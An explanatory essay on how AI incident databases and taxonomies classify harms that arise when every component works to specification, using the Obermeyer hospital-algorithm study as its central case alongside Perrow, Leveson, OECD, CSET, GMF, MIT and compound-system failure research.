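# Classifying AI harms that occur when every component works to specification

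## How a system can cause harm when none of its parts fails

AI systems sometimes harm people even when the model computes what its developers asked for, the software around it runs without error, and the staff follow their instructions. Safety engineers saw similar failures in chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft long before they saw them in AI. People who record AI incidents now have to decide how to describe such cases. One of the best documented examples is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used in the 2010s to choose patients for extra care.

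Some hospitals ran programmes that gave patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospitals used a risk score to ration them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and for those between the 55th and 97th, their own doctor decided. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 conditions against 3.8). The researchers then simulated a fairer ranking by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified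 automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm had not malfunctioned. Its developers had built it to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and it did so well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the US health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill: about $1,801 less a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues put this down to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to the way doctors and patients deal with one another. If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic illnesses, then

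E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White].

Under these conditions, an accurate prediction of cost must understate how sick Black patients are. Leaving race out of the inputs, as the developers did, does not prevent this.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. As a remedy, the researchers and the company changed the algorithm's target from future cost to an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the excess to 7,758, a cut of 84%, and they planned to include the change in a later version. The same month, two New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's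 *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, describes a method for catching the error earlier, which can identify the biased cost target from the records of 1,024 patients.

US regulators have since tightened their rules on discrimination and then loosened them. A 2024 federal rule bars hospitals and insurers from discriminating through the tools they use to guide care. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce that risk in tools that take race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the responsible US health regulator, suggests checking whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race.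 The 2019 algorithm did not measure race, so it would have passed this check. The duty to make these efforts remains in law, since a court struck out only the rule's provisions on gender identity, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms. However, Sizemore (2025), in *ACA Section 1557 Rulemaking Notice of Non-enforcement*, an insurance broker's bulletin, lists the duty among provisions that the health department said it would not enforce. In July 2026 the department also removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its regulations under a separate civil-rights law, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions From Title VI Regulations* reports.

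### What counts as a failure

A component is any part of a system that has its own job, such as a model, a filter or a sensor, but also an operator or an organisation. Its specification is the set of written requirements for its behaviour, and it fails when it does not meet them. People disagree about what counts as the specification of a model that learned its behaviour from data, but the hospital case is easier than most because the target was explicit. A design flaw is a requirement, an assumption or a division of tasks that makes harm possible even when every component carries it out correctly. The choice of cost as the target was a design flaw, and no component failed by acting on it.

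In system safety, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a ranking that places sicker patients below healthier ones. The OECD, which has published definitions for AI reporting, instead uses the word for an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, through luck or a late intervention, and definitions of "incident" differ on whether it counts. People also disagree about what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes the hospital algorithm, although an industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019) that it was a rules-based system and not AI.

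Engineers distinguish verification ("did we build the system right") from validation ("did we build the right system?"), as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) put it in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The hospital algorithm does well on verification, which compares its predictions with actual costs, but badly on validation, which checks whether the patients with high predicted costs are the ones who most need care. Fierce Healthcare reported that UnitedHealth publicly welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". Engineers would call that verification, and it doesn't answer the researchers' complaint.

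The rest of the industry was also checking how accurately algorithms predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used that measure to compare the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, so a product could score well and still have the same flaw. Validation has limits too. Kroll and colleagues point out that engineers judge correctness under assumed conditions, and neither kind of check generally captures how a complex system will behave once people use it.

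In everyday speech, it is fair to say that whoever chose cost as the prediction target failed, but the choice was a component failure only if it broke a requirement. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the choice as reasonable on its face and standard across the industry, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. If every regrettable decision counted as a failure, all accidents would be failures by definition, and the word would no longer distinguish a developer who skipped a required test from one who passed every test there was, even though the two cases call for different remedies.

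### Four routes to harm

Harm can come about without component failure in at least four ways.

- The requirement is wrong. The hospital algorithm predicted cost, as its developers required, when the programme needed a measure of illness.
- Permitted tolerances add up. If a car's camera, planning software and brakes may each take up to 0.3 seconds to respond, a car moving at 20 metres a second can travel 18 metres before it begins to slow, with every part inside its limit. (Permitted altimeter errors played a part in the midair collision over Washington in January 2025.)
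- Correct actions conflict. One software agent deletes old files to free storage, as instructed, while another relies on those files, also as instructed, as its only backup.
- The design gives people a role that they cannot reliably fill. A hospital may count on its doctors to notice a biased tool, but clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from there how the tool treats a whole population, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, observes.

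The routes can overlap. The hospital algorithm is a case of a wrong requirement, but its owner also defended it by pointing out that doctors made many of the final decisions, and that defence raises the problem of the human role.

### Perrow's system accidents and Leveson's two types

The best-known version of this general idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow focused on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand as they happen. It has tight coupling when steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with too little slack for people to stop and work out what is going on. A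 university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes spread in odd ways but slowly. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple enough to follow. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow held that such a plant will sooner or later have a "system accident", in which several failures, often minor ones, combine in a way that nobody expected. Adding safety devices does not remove the danger, because each one brings new interactions. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they result from how the system is built, however rarely they happen.

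In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, separates accidents that come from the failure of individual components from those that come from interactions among components that have not failed. In other work, Leveson calls these component failure accidents and component interaction accidents. A component interaction accident requires no failure at all, unlike Perrow's system accident, which starts from failures, even if only trivial ones.

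Leveson's usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software mistook sensor noise for a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The software met its requirements, as Leveson says it does in most accidents involving software. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* lists three ways in which reliable software can be unsafe. The software may meet a requirement that is dangerous for the system as a whole, its requirements may omit something that safety depends on, or it may meet all its requirements but also do something harmful. Leveson later built an accident model, STAMP, around such cases.

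The hospital algorithm fits Leveson's category better than Perrow's. Its parts were not tightly coupled, since the scores came out once per enrolment period and anyone with the data had months to examine them. The harm came from the interaction between a cost target and unequal access to care, which was not obscure either. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Kroll and colleagues argue that in many disasters blamed on unforeseeable complexity, the risks were well known beforehand, and organisations did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. If they are right, Perrow's theory is too fatalistic for cases like this one, and an investigator should ask who knew about the risks beforehand.

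### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

Reliability, as Leveson uses the term, is a component's ability to perform its required functions under stated conditions for a given time. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve on a test bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it will be connected to.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much harm a system can cause when no component fails. Suppose a system has ten components, each of which meets its specification in 9,999 operations out of 10,000. If they fail independently and every failure does harm, about 1,000 operations in a million will be harmful because a component failed. Now suppose that whoever wrote the requirements overlooked a situation that comes up once in every 1,000 operations, and that the specified behaviour is harmful in that situation. That adds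 about 1,000 harmful operations in which every component meets its specification, for a total of about 2,000.

The owners then spend heavily and make each component ten times as reliable. Failures now cause harm in about 100 of the million operations, but the overlooked situation still causes harm in about 1,000, and would even if the components were perfect. Only changing the requirements will reduce that number, and the owners can't identify the change they need from data on component failures, however much they collect.

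The failure figures may be little more than optimistic guesses. Leveson gives the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The looser of the two targets Leveson quotes allowed no more than one battery fire in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 50,000, which is 400 times the target rate. The batteries did fail, so these were not component interaction accidents, but Leveson notes that nobody could have checked the figure before the loss.

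### What is lost when a record names only the broken part

An incident form with a single field for the part that broke doesn't fit the hospital algorithm, because the model predicted cost correctly and the claims data were in order. An honest analyst would leave the field blank, and the case would drop out of any later count of causes. If analysts feel obliged to fill it in, they will probably name the nearest person, in this case the doctor. UnitedHealth's statement had already called the doctor's expertise the most important element in choosing patients.

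Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the doctors' judgement achieved. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement, together with other influences on enrolment, corrected very little. Selecting among the same patients by predicted illness would have given 26.9%. If the harm were recorded as the doctors' fault, a hospital would retrain them, although changing what the system predicts would have done far more.

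Accident reports in other fields have made the same mistake. Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents that involved software and found that most of the reports stopped at assigning blame, usually to the operators, without explaining why the operators had erred or why the software's requirements specified something unsafe. In 1994, US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq. The official report's chain of events says that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required in the zone, which makes this look like their mistake. Citing an independent account, Leveson points out that the pilots were following orders, because the US commander had exempted the helicopters from that rule to address a different safety concern, which the report's chain of events omits.

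## The case for recording the harm whatever its cause

An incident record can state who was harmed, how, and which AI system played a part without naming a cause, which can be left to someone with better information. The main public collections of AI incidents work roughly this way. Their editors rely on news stories, court filings and similar documents, which usually describe the harm but seldom show what happened inside the system.

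*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how little information the editors often have. At the time, the database held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 third-party reports. Several are accidents involving the same model of car. Their causes can differ, since one car may brake unexpectedly on a highway while another misreads a stop sign, but the reports often lack the technical detail an editor would need to tell the accidents apart. Developers could supply that detail, but they rarely publish how they built their systems, as Hoffmann and Frase (2023) note in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*.

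Developers don't see every harm either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms affect many people only slightly, so companies may learn of them only from the people affected. Those people can describe what happened to them but can't say which component failed.

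If a record needs only a harmed group and an AI system that contributed to the harm, it can also include design harms from the start. A case like the hospital algorithm can be recorded immediately, and an investigator can establish later that the prediction target was wrong. Harm categories also stay useful longer than technical ones, because a death or a lost benefit payment belongs in the same category whatever the technology. Sidhu and colleagues point out that under a taxonomy based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now be classified as "other".

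### What the definitions cover

The OECD counts an event, circumstance or series of events as an AI incident if harm results, "directly or indirectly", from the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The harms covered are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

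The definition lists "malfunction" as only one of three alternatives, so a harm can qualify even if nothing broke. "Development" covers a wrong requirement, such as the choice of cost as the hospital algorithm's target, and tolerances that are too loose when they add up. "One or more AI systems" covers two agents whose correct actions conflict. "Indirectly" covers cases where a person stands between the system and the harm, like the doctors who were supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes. "Circumstance" covers harms that don't come from an event in the ordinary sense, such as a ranking that disadvantages patients year after year. The definition therefore covers all four routes to harm without component failure, as long as the result is one of the listed harms. It leaves out near misses, which the OECD counts as hazards.

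The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain the word with a but-for test. A system is implicated unless the harm would probably have come about in much the same way without it. It need not be the main cause, and nobody needs to have proved a defect. They also count human operators and organisational workflows as possible parts of an AI system. A hospital's reliance on doctors to catch a biased score therefore falls inside the system, and all four routes qualify.

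The test is harder to apply when a system reproduces an existing inequality. Without the algorithm, the hospital would still have had to ration places, and if its staff had chosen patients by their past bills, many of the same patients would have been denied places. A defender could therefore argue that the algorithm made no difference. Editors have to judge such arguments without knowing what the hospital would have done instead.

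The word "event" also limits what counts as an incident. Some studies show only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events behind it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file these as "issues", the database's term for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The hospital study was statistical and named no patients. But their guide also treats a ranking or allocation imposed on an identifiable cohort as an incident, and the database lists the hospital algorithm. An editor seeing the case for the first time today could defend either classification.

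Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) requires a tighter link. Its AI Harm Framework, presented by Hoffmann and Frase, has four required elements for AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and a consequence of that system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase write that a system can do harm even when it functions as expected and people operate it as intended, so the link does not require a fault. But the harm must depend on what the AI itself did, so it is not enough for the AI to be part of a larger system that caused harm.

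Wrong requirements, accumulated tolerances and conflicting actions will usually meet this condition, because different behaviour by the AI would have prevented the harm. A badly designed human role meets it only sometimes. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall after staff failed to apply its brakes following a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase exclude the case because the crash had no link to the train's AI functions. If staff were bound to get the maintenance routine wrong sooner or later, this rule would keep a design flaw out of the records.

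The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository sets no condition about cause. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that has become public, amounts to a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption, and has caused or could cause harm. All four routes qualify in principle, and because the repository also covers algorithms and automation, its editors need not decide whether a rules-based tool is AI. But the hospital algorithm's ranking worked against patients for years, so a literal reading of "sudden" would exclude it unless the public controversy counts as the event.

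### Sorting incidents by harm

Once an incident qualifies, the CSET framework divides the harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or a damaged car, is material, so a third party can verify it. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or psychological harm, usually can't be observed directly, although its effects sometimes can. One incident may involve both. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The families lost payments and fell into debt, which is tangible harm. The model also used a second nationality as a sign of risk, which is discrimination and therefore intangible harm.

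The framework also separates harm that happened (an event) from harm that could have happened (an issue). CSET's version for the AI Incident Database adds near misses, but only for tangible harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an issue.

In the same version, tangible harm must fall on someone who is potentially identifiable, but intangible harm requires only a description of the affected group, for example by race. This makes it easier to include the hospital algorithm, whose victims the study did not name. However, CSET's definition of AI could exclude the case because it leaves out statistical and rule-based tools. Hoffmann and Frase reject a kidney function formula for that reason, although doctors had used it for decades and it underestimated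 the risk to Black patients. They cite the hospital study as an example of AI harm, but if the analyst who called that algorithm rules-based was right, their taxonomy would exclude it.

A larger sorting exercise uses the domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the project has now classified 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and language models do the classifying. The AI Incident Database gives figures by domain for an earlier set of 988:

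| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 at most, together |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the first two domains are still the largest in the full dataset. Sidhu and colleagues class the taxonomy as one of harms, but both domains describe causes. One is about who used the AI and why. In the other, 253 of the 261 incidents belong to a subdomain for systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively.

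The hospital algorithm fits naturally under discrimination, as unequal treatment that leads to unfair outcomes. No domain is reserved for physical injury, however. If a car hit a pedestrian because permitted delays added up, an analyst would probably file the case under lack of capability or robustness, as though some part had fallen short. MIT's separate severity ratings come closer to recording harm alone. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, they distinguish ten types of harm and run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on a scale based on CSET's taxonomy.

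### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues also propose a common format for incident reports. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, among them the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that filled gaps. Most of the 29 describe the incident, the harm and the setting. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the submitter, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident.

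That last item is about cause, so reporters have to judge the cause even on a form built around harm. They can choose one or more of six links, or write in another.

| Link | When it applies | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or erroneous output is the primary reason for the incident | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
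| Failure to act | The system missed something it was expected to handle | A fraud detector does not flag suspicious transactions |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A user depends on the system too much, or someone abuses it | A physician accepts a wrong treatment suggestion |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user makes a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | A system violates data protection rules |

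The OECD's definition covers harm without component failure, but these categories fit such harm poorly. The hospital algorithm was surely the main reason for the unequal ranking, but it doesn't qualify as a "direct cause" because that label applies only to malfunctions and erroneous outputs, and its cost predictions were accurate. "Contributing factor" would understate its role. The closest match is developer error, a form of human error in which the AI may function as intended but mistakes in its development lead to unintended outcomes. That category would record the choice of a prediction target that was standard across the industry as somebody's mistake.

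The form would also record harm from an unworkable human role as the user's fault. The OECD describes overreliance as a user's disregard of proper oversight, so a doctor who had no way to spot the error would still look careless. In one of its examples of user error, an automated car starts to change lanes because it has detected a collision, and the driver, unaware of the collision, stops the lane change. If the car gave no reason for the manoeuvre, the driver did what a supervising driver is supposed to do. Both acted correctly on the information they had, but the form would record a mistake by the driver.

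The optional fields are more useful. Reporters can tick a box and add a short note if the incident is linked to the training data, the AI model, unintended or wrongful use, or the interaction of multiple AI systems. An incident in which two agents followed conflicting instructions would at least be recorded as an interaction. But no field covers the system as a whole, so harm from a sound model in an unsuitable workflow has to be described in free text, which is hard to count. A stricter version of the harm-first approach would drop the mandatory question about cause, or ask someone else later. Perset and colleagues allow for this, noting that policymakers may want to seek information about causes from particular actors with privileged access.

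### Same harm, opposite remedies

Suppose two drivers of partly automated cars are injured in collisions. The first trusted the car and did not brake when it failed to detect an obstacle. The second driver's car swerved to avoid a crash, but the driver had not seen the danger and steered it back. A record of harm alone would list the two injuries identically, even though the first driver should have overridden the system and the second should have left it alone. If a manufacturer saw only the total and taught all its drivers to intervene sooner, it would make the second problem worse.

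Defenders of harm records can accept this and still reply that the records are for counting incidents and deciding what to investigate, and that investigators then find the remedy. Sidhu and colleagues similarly write that taxonomies of harm and of cause answer different questions, and that one repository can use both. The AI Incident Database already hosts both CSET's taxonomy and a taxonomy of technical causes.

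Incident counts are hard to interpret, though. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but some came from editors working through older reporting, and the batch includes a concentrated collection from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026). A rise in the total may mean that AI has become more harmful, that more people use it, or that editors and journalists have looked harder.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate these explanations without identifying causes. An analyst first fixes a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the hospital algorithm, the question might be how many patients a year lose a place to someone healthier, among all the patients whom the tool scores. The analyst then estimates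 the total harm H and the exposure E in two successive periods and compares their growth:

Δ log(H/E) = Δ log H − Δ log E.

If harmful decisions rise from 100 to 150 a year while the number of patients scored doubles, the number of harmful decisions per patient falls by a quarter.

The analyst uses the two trends to place the question in one of four categories. A harm is "escalating" if harm per exposure grows and exposure does not shrink, and "mitigating" if exposure grows but harm per exposure does not. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but their risk is no lower, and "receding" if harm per exposure falls and exposure is not growing. If the evidence is too weak for even a rough estimate, the analyst leaves the question unclassified. Mengesha and colleagues recommend investigating causes when a harm is escalating or concentrating. Defenders of harm records likewise want harms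 recorded first and causes investigated afterwards.

The test case concerns US users who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts the conversations in which the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching records for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some records describe many cases at once. The number of records rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Determining whether chatbots became more dangerous would require dividing each year's cases by the number of all conversations in which US users sought such support.

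The method works only for harm that somebody has noticed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that databases built from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. Investigators relying on such records would probably find the car crashes and the scams well before the hospital algorithm. No patient could see that someone healthier had taken a place, and the researchers needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients to show it. They also had to suspect the cause before they could find the harm, because they had to compare the scores with illness, and a comparison with cost would have shown nothing wrong.

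## The case for classifying incidents by technical cause

When customers are hurt in collisions, a car manufacturer has to find out whether its cars missed obstacles or drivers overrode correct manoeuvres. Supporters of cause labels want incident records to include this information. Unlike "physical injury", a label such as "limited training data" helps an engineer decide which part of the system to examine and what kind of test to run.

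Classifying incidents by cause can also group cases that harm categories separate. Suppose that three chatbots rely on outdated search indexes. A hospital's chatbot recommends an old drug dose, a bank's quotes an old interest rate, and a housing office's cites a repealed rule. A harm taxonomy would file these under health, money and rights, while a taxonomy of causes would group them as one recurring problem, which might persuade chatbot software makers to build a shared fix. Developers can also use such records before anything goes wrong. Paeth and colleagues describe a feature of the AI Incident Database called Risk Checklists, which retrieves past incidents by the system's purpose, its technology and the likely cause, so a team about to launch a translation tool can look up what happened to earlier ones.

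### How GMF works

The labels behind the checklists come from the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which Pittaras and McGregor presented in a 2023 workshop paper, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Goals describe what an AI system was for, such as translation or face recognition. Methods and technologies describe how its developers built it, for instance with a transformer. Failure causes are the technical reasons for the harm, such as "concept drift", in which the world changes after training and the patterns the model learned no longer hold.

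Annotators seldom have anything to go on but news reports, so they work from what they know to what they have to infer:

1. The annotator reads the reports, marks the relevant passages and assigns a goal, which the reports nearly always reveal.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and the methods that others assigned to them.
3. From these, the reports and general technical knowledge, the annotator infers the system's methods.
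4. The annotator adds earlier incidents with the same methods to the comparison.
5. The annotator infers the failure causes from everything gathered so far.

The annotator links each label to a passage, explains the choice in a comment and marks the label "known" or "potential". On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known technical failure is one that "almost certainly contributes" to the system's failure, and a potential one "probably contributes" to it.

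Pittaras and McGregor's worked example is the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The goal was clearly translation. The database already held two incidents with that goal, one about gender bias in Google Translate and one about a Chinese app that produced a racial slur. The annotators read in news coverage that Facebook had switched to neural networks and that Arabic has many dialects. From this they inferred two failure causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data", without examining the model.

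By 2024, GMF covered 188 incidents. In the first 41, annotators assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, and 51% of all labels were only "potential". The two confidence levels are a sensible way to handle thin evidence, and anyone who distrusts the "potential" labels can leave them out of a count. However, annotators also consult the labels on similar incidents, so a wrong guess about one translation system makes the same guess more likely for the next, and a cause may seem to recur more often than it does.

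### Which labels fit a design flaw or an interaction

The most common known failures in GMF are "generalization failure" (68 incidents), "unsafe exposure or access" (47), "lack of transparency" (42), "distributional bias" (39) and "misinformation generation hazard" (36). Some of these can occur without anything breaking, as when a model is opaque but works as its developers specified. Pittaras and McGregor also count design and specification problems as possible failure causes, so GMF doesn't exclude design flaws in principle.

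But none of the five covers a wrong target or a conflict between correct parts. An annotator labeling the hospital algorithm would probably choose "distributional bias", since the harm fell on one racial group. That label might lead an engineer to look for more representative data, but better data of the same kind would only have made the cost predictions more accurate. If one software agent deletes files that another needs as a backup, the annotator can attach several labels, but they don't record how the causes combined. The annotator would have to explain that in the comments, which are hard to count.

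Paeth and colleagues, who include both of GMF's creators, acknowledge that its focus on technical causes is in tension with the database's wider scope. The database includes harm "without technical failings", such as deliberate deepfakes and some harms to society at large. Their answer is that nobody needs to apply GMF to those incidents. This avoids misleading labels, but it also means that nobody can tell from GMF's totals how common design harms are.

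### Entity, intent and timing

MIT's AI Risk Repository includes a causal taxonomy that does not require a technical failure. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, adapted it from an earlier list of ways in which AI might become dangerous. An analyst answers three questions about each risk:

| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes it? | Human; AI; other (human-AI interaction, or unclear) |
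| Intent: is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional (expected); unintentional (unexpected); other (unclear) |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment; after deployment; other (both, or unclear) |

The team used these questions to code 1,480 risks from published frameworks, and attributed 42% of them to AI and 38% to humans. MIT's incident tracker also applies the taxonomy to real incidents, although the reports behind its labels vary in quality and detail, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident view*.

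The taxonomy counts harm as "unintentional" if the outcome was unexpected, whether or not a component failed. The harm caused by the two agents with conflicting instructions would be classified as AI, unintentional and after deployment. A delivery robot that hit someone because its camera had broken would be classified the same way. Because the taxonomy doesn't consider component failure, it can include harms that occur without it but can't distinguish them from ordinary breakdowns.

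The hospital algorithm is harder to classify. People chose the target and the algorithm produced the ranking, so an analyst could defend choosing any of the three entities. The timing is also unclear, because people chose the target before deployment but the harm occurred afterward. Even the intent is open to argument, because the definition depends on what someone expected rather than wanted. If a developer had foreseen the racial gap and accepted it to save money, the harm would count as intentional.

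Classifying these cases as "Other" leaves their cause unresolved. Slattery and colleagues use that label for 21% of risks when recording which entity caused them, but it covers both interactions between people and AI and risks whose source was ambiguous. They acknowledge that assigning each risk to a human or an AI simplifies how harm arises, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would apply the categories consistently.

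### A taxonomy built around boundaries

A compound AI system joins several components, such as a retriever that finds documents and a language model that answers questions from them. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts 150 incidents in such systems by the boundary between components where the trouble began. Of these, 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. The other 53 were anonymised reports from companies, collected between January 2024 and December 2025.

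Paul and Nandy included only incidents that involved at least two interacting AI or machine-learning components, had a documented root-cause analysis, and either affected users or triggered an alert to the on-call engineer. They excluded cloud-provider outages and other external causes unless the system's own architecture had made them worse.

Two researchers independently coded each incident for the boundary, how the problem spread, how and when someone detected it, and the root cause. They then merged their codes into 23 failure modes in five categories.

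| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common modes (share of all 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Outdated search index (10.7%); mismatch between queries and documents (7.3%); malicious text in retrieved material (4.0%) |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented answers from poor context (8.0%); changed output format (5.3%); bypassed safety rules (4.0%) |
| Tool | 29 | 19.3% | Slow responses that hold up other parts (6.7%); changed data structure (5.3%); escalating permissions (4.0%) |
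| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries or deadlock (6.0%); agents starved of resources (5.3%); build-up of failed tasks (4.0%) |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Mismatched data types (5.3%); mismatched text encoding (4.7%); exhausted usage limits (3.3%) |

The researchers' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

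If chance alone would produce 10% agreement, a kappa of 0.84 means that the coders agreed on about 86% of incidents. That is high, but they reached it only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. It shows that two colleagues could come to agree on the labels, but is weaker evidence that strangers would choose the same ones.

Paul and Nandy also provide some of the best evidence that engineers can act on such labels. They built a test system with six components, introduced one fault for each of the 23 modes, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Enforcing strict data types at every boundary removed 92% of the integration failures. Automatic checks on the quality of what passed between components caught 73% of the cases in which answers silently got worse. Paul and Nandy tested only one system and derived the faults from their own taxonomy, so the safeguards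 may work less well against problems that nobody has catalogued.

### How far a boundary category helps

In one of Paul and Nandy's cases, a question-answering system ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its answers had deteriorated. Engineers had rebuilt the search index, which slightly changed how the system measured similarity between texts. The retriever still returned documents, but 40% of them were now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. The quality score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Paul and Nandy write that "no single component is broken", and every automatic check passed because the checks covered things like speed and error rates within each component.

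A category for boundaries between components lets analysts count such cases. It suits harms from accumulated tolerances and conflicting actions, two of the ways harm can occur without a component failing. Silent degradation of this kind occurred in 51% of the incidents and took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. These figures give monitoring teams good reason to check the links between components as well as the components.

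But a boundary label does not establish that every component met its specification. If a rebuilt index is incompatible with the retriever, the rebuild failed if a written requirement called for compatibility, and otherwise the flaw lay in the requirements. Paul and Nandy did not code this difference, so their 150 incidents cannot all be counted as harm without component failure. Some of their modes look like ordinary defects. In one case, software without a sensible limit on retries spent $2,400 in a weekend repeating a request that could not succeed.

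The other two routes mostly fall outside the study. The hospital algorithm's target was wrong regardless of what the algorithm was connected to. A human role that nobody could fill might appear in a root-cause report, but the taxonomy covers only technical failure modes. Paul and Nandy leave out organisational problems, such as too few on-call staff or missing emergency instructions, although they note that these interact with technical ones.

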